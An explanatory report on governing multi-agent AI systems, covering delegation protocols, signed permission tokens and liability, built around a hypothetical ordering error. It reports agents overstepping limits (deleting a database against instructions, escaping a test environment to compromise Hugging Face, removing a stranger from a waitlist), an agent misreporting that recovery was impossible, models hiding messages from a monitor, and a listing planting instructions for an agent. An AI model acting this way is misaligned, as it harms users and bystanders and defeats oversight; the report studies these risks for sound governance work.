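# Governing AI agents that act together: visibility, traceability, control and liability

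## What does it mean for AI agents to be governable?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a search engine or a payment service, observes the result, and repeats until it finishes. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and place orders. An agent can also pass part of its work to another agent, which a different company may run. People can govern these agents to the extent that they can see what the agents do (visibility), trace an outcome to its causes and to someone who answers for it (traceability), limit or stop the agents while they run (control), and settle who pays for harm (liability). Agents don't come with these features, so someone has to build each one, and when several companies' agents share a task, it is often unclear who is responsible for doing so.

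### How agents work and hand on work

A present-day agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. The model cannot buy anything on its own. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe two layers of software around the model. The harness runs a loop that turns the model's output into an action and feeds the outcome back as new input. It can also make the agent wait for a person's approval. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to outside services. Reid and colleagues define a system without the loop as a workflow or a prompt, not an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) instead treats agency as a matter of degree, high in systems that act over long periods with little help and low in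 those that only aid a human decision. When an agent is said to plan, the word describes a pattern in its output, and Reid and colleagues caution against reading human-like understanding or intent into it.

Agents form a multi-agent system as soon as one agent's behaviour can affect another's, whether through a message, a shared file or a formal request. In coding products, the clearest example, an orchestrator splits a job among sub-agents that work in parallel. Each handoff passes on data, instructions and usually some of the orchestrator's authority.

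Two open standards cover these connections. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), links an agent to tools and data. The host, which is the application that contains the model, connects to servers that can offer functions for the model to execute, data for it to read and templates for prompts. Since the July 2026 version, every request has been self-contained. The sample request published with that version contains the name of the tool, the arguments, and the name and version of the calling program (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026). Those fields do not identify the person for whom the program is calling, so a separate authorisation step has to do that. The specification requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before they invoke any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this rule. Developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, so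 what they choose to build around those kits matters a great deal.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, covers delegation from one agent to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history. Messages carry text, files or structured data, and an Artifact is whatever the task produced. The client sees the other agent's card, the task's identifier and the task's states, such as "working", "input required" or "completed", but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. That agent may well call MCP servers of its own, and A2A does not describe those calls. This opacity appeals to companies that want to cooperate without exposing their systems, but it also hides much of what an investigator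 would later want to see.

Sources disagree about how far companies have gone in connecting AI agents. A common protocol is meant to spare businesses from building a custom connection between every pair of agents, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists production uses in supply chains, finance and mobile phones, and reports that more than 150 organisations support the standard. However, the foundation hosts both A2A and MCP, so it has good reason to present adoption generously. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding. The infrastructure is probably some way ahead of routine use.

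*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, distinguishes three roles around an agent. The developer builds the model, the deployer builds and operates the larger system on top of it, and the user starts a particular agent and gives it its goals. One company can hold several of these roles or share a role with other companies. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI develops the model and shares the deployer's role with the firm that builds the app. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. When an employee types an instruction, the employee is the user and the employer is normally the principal.

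### An order that goes wrong

In a hypothetical example, a retailer tells its ordering agent to buy 1,000 units of a product at about $12 each, with a spending limit of $15,000. The ordering agent asks Company S's search agent for an offer, then hands the purchase to Company P's checkout agent. It does not pass on the limit. The search agent returns an offer at $12 but omits that the price is per unit and that the seller supplies the product only in cases of ten. The checkout agent buys 1,000 cases, or 10,000 units, for $120,000, which is eight times the limit.

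The retailer keeps the 1,000 units it wanted, worth $12,000 to it, and resells the other 9,000 for $18,000, or $2 apiece. Its loss is therefore $120,000 − $12,000 − $18,000 = $90,000.

Both factors in the accident are on Reid and colleagues' list of risk factors. Semantic divergence occurs when companies use the same words, fields or units with different meanings. Cross-boundary irreversibility means that once an agent has committed its principal to a deal with another organisation, the principal cannot undo the deal alone and must rely on cooperation, contract or the courts. The closest operating system that they describe is Pactum's software, whose agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within preset bounds, but a human still negotiates for the supplier. An order that passes through three companies' agents is therefore a modest extrapolation from current practice.

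The roles are less clear than the definitions suggest. The retailer is clearly the principal of its ordering agent. Company P deploys the checkout agent, but that agent spends the retailer's money during the purchase. One could argue that it acts for P, for the retailer or for both, and the answer matters when deciding who bears the $90,000.

### Four features and their order

Visibility is information about who uses agents, where, why and how. The retailer lacks it if it does not know that agents from S and P took part in its purchase, or if it knows only the final state of the task. For example, Company P's agent could accurately report "completed" because the purchase went through. Shavit and colleagues propose that deployers give users a ledger of the agent's actions, and suggest that deployers also expose what the agent receives from tools and other agents. *Visibility into AI Agents*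 addresses the wider problem of who should hold such information.

Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through the actions that led to it and to the people who authorised them. It requires visibility, because nobody can follow a step that left no record, but records alone are not enough. Reid and colleagues point out that logs, identities and monitoring stay within each organisation unless someone builds a link between them, so an investigator might be unable to connect the three companies' logs even if each company kept flawless logs of its own agent. Without Company S's records, for instance, the retailer cannot tell whether the seller's listing lacked the case size or the search agent dropped it, and these faults have different remedies.

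Control is the ability to limit, pause, correct or stop agents while they run. Pausing the ordering agent achieves nothing once the checkout agent has the job. To intervene, someone has to trace the task in real time, so that they know where it has gone and under whose authority. For the same reason, Shavit and colleagues want the original user to be able to shut down every sub-agent that an agent has started. Some controls work without tracing. If the retailer had capped the payment account itself at $15,000, the payment would have failed without anyone tracing anything. A cap like this requires little information, but it would also stop a legitimate order for $16,000 and miss a mix-up between units and cases whenever the total stayed under the cap.

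Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, and liability is the legal duty to pay for it or put it right. Shavit and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of assigning them with a user, not based in Japan, who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate them, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each party can therefore blame another, and one that had no reasonable means of preventing the loss may even have to pay for it. Resolving the dispute requires knowing who controlled which step. A legal rule can make the deployer, for example, pay regardless of fault, but a claimant must still show whose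 agent placed the order. Shavit and colleagues propose, as a minimum, that at least one human being or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

Liability in turn gives a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes a reason to keep records and install limits. Shavit and colleagues treat this effect as a key goal of allocating accountability. If nobody expects to pay, the records needed to show who should pay may never be created.

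### Where the idea comes from

The terms "traceable" and "governable" entered official policy before agents of this kind existed. In February 2020, after 15 months of work by an advisory board, the US Department of Defense included both in its five principles for using AI, set out in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. "Traceable" required that relevant personnel understand the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. "Governable" required that systems fulfil their intended functions, that the department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that it keeps "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Both principles address one organisation with authority over its own systems. Traceability in this sense also mostly concerns how a system was developed,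 rather than how a single transaction moves through it.

The OpenAI paper applied these concerns to agents and divided the work among developers, deployers and users. Three of its seven practices, legibility, attributability and interruptibility, correspond closely to visibility, traceability and control. Shavit and colleagues acknowledged that a developer cannot guarantee in advance how its model will behave, so they looked for practices that do not depend on how the developer trained it.

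In *Beyond Autonomy*, Pan and Hou (2026) argue that a system has a "governability gap" if it lacks safeguards that can block an agent's misbehaviour, notice it and repair the damage without relying on the model's alignment (how well its conduct matches what people intend). They criticise the common practice of writing safeguards into the prompt. An agent instructed to update one brand's training materials may alter another brand's instead, and if the only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt, nothing blocks the change. They propose routing every action through a gateway that checks permissions and scope regardless of the model's output. They treat governability as a precondition for giving agents more autonomy.

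The definition is useful, but it fits the ordering example imperfectly. It refers to misbehaviour, and it is hard to say that any agent in the example misbehaved in the ordinary sense. One left out a limit, another left out a case size, and the third bought what it took the order to be. Independence from the model is also harder to achieve than the definition suggests. In Pan and Hou's own system, the reviewer that inspects risky plans is a second call to a language model, so the strict guarantee covers the gateway's fixed checks but not the review. The gateway works because one company's platform routes every action through it, and no such gateway covers the retailer, S and P together.

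### One organisation, shared rules, or no common authority

Reid and colleagues base their framework on this difference. They classify a deployment by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose any rules it likes on the whole system. It trusts the agents because it knows where they come from. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy their own agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they may negotiate themselves or take from a mediating party such as a marketplace. Trust then depends on those rules. In open environments, there is no central authority. Participants may adopt common standards voluntarily, but an agent has to treat an unknown counterparty as untrustworthy until it can verify otherwise.

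A company's decisions about where to deploy its agents determine the setting, and more capable agents do not by themselves change it. But a company can misjudge which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a system designed to deal with human customers or suppliers leaves singular governance as soon as one of them starts using an agent, because the company does not control that agent. The retailer could make the same mistake if it thought of its purchase as the work of one ordering agent.

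If the retailer had run all three agents, it could have required every offer to state the unit of sale, read all the logs and stopped the checkout agent itself. With S and P involved, governance is federated if all three companies have joined a marketplace with common rules, and the marketplace could impose the same requirement on everyone's offers. If the ordering agent found the other two on the open internet, the retailer can configure only its own agent and payment account, and otherwise depends on whatever standards S and P have chosen to adopt.

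## What goes wrong when agents act together?

The retailer, Company S and Company P could each have tested their own agent thoroughly without preventing the $90,000 loss. The search agent returned a real offer at the right price, and the checkout agent bought the quantity that the order appeared to request. Each agent could well have passed a test on its own, because the harm came from information that one agent had and another lacked. Reid and colleagues warn that failures of this kind can arise between agents, outside the control of any single organisation.

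Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect in a small experiment, reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention is safe if everyone on the road follows it. In 40 simulated scenes, models without this extra training failed to clear a path in 2 (5%), while the two specialised models failed in 31 (77.5%). The experiment shows that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, but not how often this happens, because the researchers built the clash in deliberately and GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

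### Misread handoffs

A handoff usually goes wrong when the sending agent condenses what it has into a message and omits a detail that the next agent needs. The message doesn't show that anything is missing, so the receiving agent's model fills the gap with whatever is most common. The result passes any format check, and the next agent treats it as an instruction. In the purchasing example, the retailer sent "1,000" as a number of units, the seller received it as a number of cases, and no software reported an error.

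*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar recorded case. One agent had the rules for logging in to a service, including the required username format, but did not pass them to the agent supervising the task. The supervisor did not ask, and kept supplying the wrong username until the task failed.

A single question would have prevented either failure, and agents built on better models may ask such questions more often. Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents that share a goal to become rarer as models improve. But they add that agents must still recognise what needs coordinating, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar setting, and must mean the same things by the same words. For example, two agents can discuss "1,000" at length without discovering that one means units and the other cases.

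### How errors spread and add up

Once an agent passes on an error, later agents build on it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes how an invented fact, a misdirected message or a wrong tool call can persist through successive rounds and cause further failures that hide the original cause.

Hammond and colleagues tested how well facts survive when a language model repeatedly rewrites a text. They took 100 news articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite the articles in different styles. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. This happened without any tampering, but attackers can also use content passed between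 agents to spread falsehoods or exploit the permissions of an agent further along. In one simulation that Hammond and colleagues cite, a single malicious image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and errors are independent of one another, the chance that all 50 succeed is

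0.99^50 ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. For 100 steps it is about 37%. To complete 50 steps without error 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time.

This is the chance that no step fails, which is lower than the chance of a good result because an agent can often notice a failed step and try again. The calculation also applies to one agent that takes all 50 steps. Dividing the work among several agents adds handoffs, which are extra steps with their own error rates. Errors in a handoff are harder to fix because the receiving agent cannot see what the sender left out.

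### False consensus among copies of a model

The assumption of independence fails when the agents run on the same model. Hammond and colleagues expect this to be common because training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can do it, and even rival models learn from overlapping data. Agents from different companies may therefore share weaknesses.

Shared errors can make a long chain more reliable on average than independent errors would. In the 50-step calculation, suppose that the same model runs every step, misreads one kind of order that makes up 1% of all orders, and otherwise never errs. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time, but all 50 steps succeed on 99% of orders and all 50 fail on the rest.

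But they also make a second opinion much less useful. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and all three are wrong together 0.1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both figures are 10%. A unanimous wrong answer is then a hundred times as likely, and a person who sees three matching answers cannot tell whether the agents' errors are independent. Real systems fall between these extremes.

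Agents can also reach a false consensus after starting from different answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on how the arrangement of agents affects their errors, examines groups that had to settle on a probability. In one case, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence produced a confident probability, although no later agent had checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These two cases illustrate how false consensus can arise but don't show how common it is.

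Shared information can cause as much damage as a shared model. If the retailer had added a fourth agent to review the purchase and given it the same order with the case size missing, that agent would probably have approved the purchase whatever model it ran on.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to achieve it together, as in the driving experiment. Conflict occurs when agents whose objectives partly differ reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as sellers' agents jointly keeping prices high.

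The purchasing error looks like miscoordination, since all three agents were meant to complete the retailer's order. If Company P earned a commission on the value of each sale, however, its interests would partly diverge from the retailer's, and the case would be closer to conflict. The classification assumes that agents pursue their objectives competently. Hammond and colleagues cover incompetence and vulnerability separately, under seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and security.

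One example of conflict comes from a benchmark in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake or a common pasture. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived in only 54% of runs. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more, which was sensible for each agent but hastened the collapse.

Agents acting together can produce an outcome that no single agent would have produced. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both offered a biology textbook for about $24 million. This can happen if one program always charges 0.998 times its rival's price and the other always charges 1.27 times the first one's. Each rule is harmless if the rival's price stays fixed, but together they raise the price by about 27% every round, so a $100 book passes $20 million after about 52 rounds.

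That episode did no damage, but pricing algorithms may have done some in the German petrol market. Filling stations began adopting them in 2017, which raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. However, higher margins are indirect evidence of collusion, and the algorithms were not language-model agents.

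Language models can also coordinate in ways that are hard to detect. In one experiment, researchers told a model to hide a message in harmless-looking text for a second model to decode, while an equally capable model monitored the exchange. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18% of the time. Because the researchers asked for the concealment, the experiment shows that models can hide messages but not whether they tend to do so unprompted. It still suggests that people cannot rule out collusion just by having another model read the agents' messages.

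More capable models should reduce miscoordination, because every agent gains from solving it. But conflict and collusion come from the agents' objectives, and Hammond and colleagues note that greater capability may make both worse.

### How often agents fail each other

The best-known count of these failures was published by Cemri and colleagues in 2025 and is now dated. They examined seven open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Expert annotators read an initial set of traces, the records of what the agents did, and drew up a list of 14 failure modes. A language model then helped apply the list to a larger set of 1,642 traces. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, depending on the framework.

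About 32% of the recorded failures fell under "inter-agent misalignment", the study's term for miscoordination. The other two categories were faults in the system's design and inadequate checking of results. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 36.94% for the same category, from an earlier version of the study with just over 200 traces. Both figures are about a third of failures, not of tasks.

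The category is also broad. Its largest component, about 13 of the 32 percentage points, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which could also occur in an agent working alone. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for about 7 points. Withholding information, the fault closest to the missing case size, accounts for less than 1. The agents in these frameworks also worked under one operator, so the figures give little idea of how often handoffs between companies go wrong.

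Research from 2026 mostly measures other things. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) compares automatically designed teams of agents with a much simpler method, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. The simple method was consistently more accurate, often at less than 10% of the computing cost. With this method, a single GPT-5 model reliably beat the most sophisticated teams built on the older GPT-4o, using less than half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Newer models have since overtaken all the models tested. The tests covered reasoning problems rather than purchases or other actions in the world.

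The result also refines the argument about copies. Asking one model repeatedly and taking a vote does help, because its random mistakes tend to cancel out, leaving only the ones it makes every time.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is closer to Cemri and colleagues' work. It classifies failures in discussions between agents and allows several labels for one failure, because the causes often interact. But it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often communication fails overall.

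### Incidents outside the laboratory

Most of the prominent incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved a single agent that did something its user or tester had not wanted, so they provide limited evidence about how agents interact.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin noticed the loss, made it public and recovered the data, although the agent had told him recovery was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company moved to separate test databases from live ones. Only one agent was involved, and the company that supplied it took responsibility.

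The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came a year later, in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' abilities. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, an agent left its controlled environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems to pursue the objective it had been given. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* attributes the attack to a combination of OpenAI models. Both descriptions could be true if several models worked within one agent. This was a containment failure, and it belongs with the single-agent cases unless the interaction between the models turns out to have mattered.

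OpenAI announced the intrusion itself, but it is unclear whether OpenAI or Hugging Face detected it first. It is also unclear who will be held legally responsible. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents. The intrusion was not an isolated case. RMIT's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* reports that Anthropic disclosed unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during testing, and that OpenAI disclosed unauthorised access to four.

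In the Australian gym case, a man the press calls Andrew asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to book his classes. The agent got around the booking system's limits and reserved classes well beyond the permitted period. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed the customer who was first on the list. Andrew had not explicitly approved this and the agent could not reverse it, according to Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency (ASD, 2026). ABC News reported the case on 10 August 2026.

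The harm was small, as a stranger lost a place in a queue. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) recounts that Andrew found out because the agent told him what it had done. This too was a single-agent failure, since no other agent had misled OpenClaw or passed it a faulty task. Responsibility is harder to settle. Axios lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user as parties who might share it. When someone runs an open-source agent for themselves, the deployer and the user may be the same person.

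## How can an agent prove who it is and for whom it acts?

Responsibility for a bad order is easier to settle if the companies involved knew at the time whose agents they were dealing with. When the retailer's order reaches Company P, P needs to know which agent sent it, who that agent's principal is, and what the agent may do. P can know one of these without knowing the others. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares knowing an agent's identity to knowing who is at the door, which does not settle whether to open it. A service can also confirm that an agent has permission without learning the name of the person who gave it.

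Authentication establishes who an agent is, and authorisation gives it permission to act. Both usually rely on digital signatures. A company or agent signs data with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. A valid signature does not show that the data is true or that the signer had any right to sign it.

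### Which agent is it?

"The same agent" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, the agent (a model set up with particular instructions, tools and credentials) and the workload (one running copy of that agent). Thousands of workloads may run from one configuration at once. A retailer disputing a purchase needs to identify the workload that made it, while a developer that finds a defect in a model needs to find every agent built on that model. Flanagan reports that engineers discussed this ambiguity in existing software identifiers at the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

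In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. The identifier could also lead to information about other systems of the same kind, just as identifying one Boeing 747 leads to records about that type of aircraft. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where systems can have a large effect, such as by making payments or contacting real people.

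The identifier should also stop working if someone alters the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes a short-lived identity bound to the signature of the agent's current code and model, which other software would check whenever the agent performs a critical operation. The check would expose a swapped model, but not an unchanged model that behaves badly. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model can produce different outputs from the same input, and that an attacker can manipulate an agent's instructions without changing the model. All three agents in the purchasing example would have passed the check.

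### One handoff with OAuth, and then several

South, Marro and colleagues propose three signed tokens to connect an agent to the user it acts for in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and the third records that the user has authorised the agent within stated limits. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that websites already use for permissions and sign-in. Zhou and Zhang add in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that such records only support a decision about access, and the service receiving the request must still enforce the limits.

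OAuth 2.1, the version that MCP uses, works well for one handoff. Suppose the retailer wants its ordering agent to use a payment service. An employee signs in to an authorisation server, which the payment service trusts, and approves a list of permissions for the agent. The server gives the agent an access token that states those permissions and expires after a set time. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the payment service checks it. The agent never sees the employee's password.

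The difficulty starts when the ordering agent hands the purchase to Company P's checkout agent. If it passes on its own token, the payment service may not be able to tell the two agents apart, and P's agent gets every permission in the token, including ones it does not need. Alternatively, the ordering agent can ask the authorisation server to exchange the token for a new one. Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that the new token does not record the original chain of authorisation. Only the server can narrow the permissions, and companies that use different servers must arrange in advance to trust each other's tokens.

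The objection about the chain is slightly too strong, because the token-exchange standard has an optional field that names the party now acting and can also list earlier actors. However, a service at the end of several handoffs cannot count on receiving that list, and it must not use the list to decide on access, because the standard treats earlier actors as information only. Otsuka and colleagues likewise conclude that OAuth handles one handoff well but lacks a way to chain several.

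### Permissions that can only shrink

The attenuation rule limits what agents can pass on. If A_n is the set of permissions after the nth handoff and A_0 is the set that the principal granted, then

A_n ⊆ A_(n−1), and therefore A_n ⊆ A_0.

No agent can receive a permission that the principal did not grant, however long the chain becomes. Numerical limits cannot increase either, so an ordering agent with a limit of $15,000 could give the checkout agent a limit of $12,500, but not $16,000. Some systems use a language model to select the permissions for a subtask. The model may select too many, but Zhou and Zhang explain that cryptographic attenuation prevents the next agent from getting more than the previous one had.

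The rule limits each handoff but not their sum. An agent with a $15,000 limit could give three sub-agents $15,000 each without breaking the rule, and together they could spend $45,000. To prevent this, some party has to keep a running total.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which Prakash published in March 2026, builds attenuation into the token. For a single handoff, it uses an ordinary signed token. For longer chains, the token is a list of signed blocks. Agents can add blocks but cannot change or remove earlier ones.

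The principal, or a system acting for it, signs the authority block. This block names the principal and sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of handoffs, which is three by default. Each agent that passes on the work adds a delegation block signed with its own key. This block names the sending and receiving agents, can narrow the permissions and must state a purpose. Whoever verifies the token checks all the blocks together and rejects the token if any block allows more than an earlier one did.

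When the work is finished, the last agent may add a completion block that records the cost, a digital fingerprint of the result and whether anyone verified it. By default, this is only the agent's report on its own work. The agent that delegated the task, or an outside party, can check the result and sign as well, but the protocol does not require it.

A verifier needs an agent's public key to check its signatures. Long-lived agents publish theirs in a document on their company's web domain. A temporary sub-agent gets a new key that also serves as its identifier, and its token typically expires within minutes. Prakash argues that an attacker who took over a domain could not forge a long-lived agent's document without detection, because the agent signs it with its private key. This holds only if the verifier already knows the real public key, since the attacker could otherwise publish a new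 key and sign a new document with it.

Prakash measured the size of the protocol's tokens and the time the protocol adds. A chained token with no handoffs takes up about 450 to 520 bytes, depending on the programming language. Each handoff adds 340 to 380 bytes, so a token with five handoffs stays under 2.5 kilobytes, and verifying it takes less than a millisecond. In a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds, or less than 0.1%. The protocol's computing overhead therefore looks negligible, but the test had only ten runs. Prakash also measured everything on one machine, so the figures omit the time needed to fetch another company's key over the internet.

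The attack tests made 100 attempts at each of six kinds of attack. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, ordinary signed tokens rejected 400, and a system without signatures rejected none. Ordinary tokens missed handoffs beyond the permitted number and handoffs with no stated purpose. They have no handoff counter and do not require a purpose, so these tests mostly show that they lack two of AIP's features. AIP's purpose rule is also weak, since any text satisfies it. Repeating each attack 100 times adds little, because a signature check gives the same result each time.

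Prakash designed AIP, chose the seven criteria for comparing it with other designs, and scored the designs. AIP meets all seven criteria, and no other design meets more than four. Prakash acknowledges that AIP has not yet been compared with a working OAuth 2.1 system in a controlled test. The table below draws on Prakash's descriptions of the other designs, which are more useful than the scores.

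| Design | How it works | Can an agent narrow its own permissions before passing them on? | Main limit between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | Any holder can add restrictions to the token, which relies on a shared secret | Yes | Every verifier needs the secret, so any verifier could forge a token |
| Biscuit | Holders add signed blocks, which others check with public keys | Yes | It is only a token format and has no standard way to look up agents or to work with MCP and A2A |
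| SPIFFE | A company's infrastructure issues certificates to running programs | No | It identifies the program but does not state what the program may do |
| IETF drafts of early 2026 | They add information about agents and their owners to existing standards | No | No single draft covers permissions that narrow over several handoffs |

AIP's chained tokens are Biscuit tokens with several of the missing parts added. The sources disagree about SPIFFE. Prakash considers it too slow to issue certificates for agents that exist only for one task, but reports no measurement of the delay. Otsuka and colleagues rate it, together with the IETF's related work, as the most mature option for authentication and describe its credentials as short-lived. SPIFFE's need for dedicated infrastructure is probably a more serious obstacle than the delay, at least for small sellers.

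### The order with a signed limit

With a chained token, the ordering agent could not have left out the $15,000 limit, because the limit is in the block the retailer signed and the agent cannot pass on its authority without that block. The payment service would have compared the $120,000 price with the limit and refused the request, and the retailer would not have lost $90,000.

This assumes that the payment service compares the two numbers. AIP's verifier checks that the stated limit is not negative and that no agent has raised it, but Prakash leaves it to other software to track how much an agent has spent. Without a running total, the checkout agent could spend the same $120,000 by placing eight orders for $15,000 each, all within the limit.

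Even a running total can fail if two requests arrive at the same moment, because both may read the old balance before either reduces it. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe this problem and propose reserving the money first, then issuing a permission that works only once and for one exact payment. They work for ChainIT, which sells a system of this kind, but the timing problem exists with or without their product.

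Like a cap on the payment account, a signed limit would miss a smaller mix-up between units and cases. For example, the token would have authorised 100 cases instead of 100 units, because the cases cost only $12,000.

### The confused deputy

A program is a confused deputy when it uses its permission on behalf of someone who lacks that permission. The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an incident with a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write in a directory that contained billing records. A user with no access to those records gave the compiler the billing file's name as the place to save its output, and the compiler overwrote the records. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a recent system that treats the way one agent gains permissions through another as the same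 kind of problem.

Suppose Company S's search agent can read product listings but cannot spend money. A dishonest seller writes in a listing that the buyer must order 1,000 cases at once, and the search agent passes this on to the ordering agent. If the ordering agent treats the text as an instruction, it will use its own permission to spend, and every signature in the transaction will be valid.

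One solution is for an agent to act only under the permissions that arrive with a request and never add its own. A request from the search agent would carry permission to search but not to pay, so the purchase would fail. However, the ordering agent must read offers to decide what to buy, and a misleading offer can still influence a purchase the agent is authorized to make. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish information that an agent may use in a decision from information that grants authority. This distinction is hard to maintain because a language model receives instructions and outside information mixed in the same text.

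Zhou and Zhang also warn that permission for one action does not imply permission for the next. For instance, an agent that is allowed to read a document might not be allowed to send it to an agent at another company.

### Shared accounts and unverifiable links

Many agents have no identity of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate entities with their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret codes that give a program access to a service. The rest let agents use credentials issued to people. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that sharing credentials makes it difficult to establish who did what. If an agent signs in as an employee, the service may be unable to distinguish its actions from the employee's.

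API keys and many access tokens work for anyone who obtains them, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends tokens with narrow permissions, short lifetimes and a designated recipient. It also points to methods that tie a token to a key held by the sender, so that a thief who has only the token cannot use it. Withdrawing a permission before it expires is a separate problem of control.

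An Agent Card in the A2A protocol contains whatever identity the agent's operator declares, as Prakash points out, so the card alone does not prove that identity. A2A supports signed cards, and a signature can show that nobody has altered the card since it was signed. But an impostor could write a card in Company P's name and sign it with its own key. The retailer would need independent evidence that the key belongs to P, such as a link to P's web domain or an entry in a registry the retailer trusts.

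A chain of delegations can also break in the middle. Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked an IETF mailing list in May for guidance on chains in which one handoff uses a browser cookie or an API key instead of a signed delegation. If Company P's checkout agent uses P's API key to contact a payment processor, the processor sees only that someone with P's key sent the request. It cannot verify that the retailer authorised the purchase and has to take P's word for it, even if every earlier handoff carried a valid signature.

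### The privacy cost of identifiers

An identifier that helps investigators trace an agent can also help others track the person behind it. Flanagan is particularly concerned about identifiers that would let different services link one person's activities. Visiting several airline websites reveals an interest in flying, but the instructions a person gives an agent may also reveal a medical condition, the most they will pay, and a job interview they want to keep from their employer. No single company needs all this information, but persistent identifiers could allow someone to piece it together.

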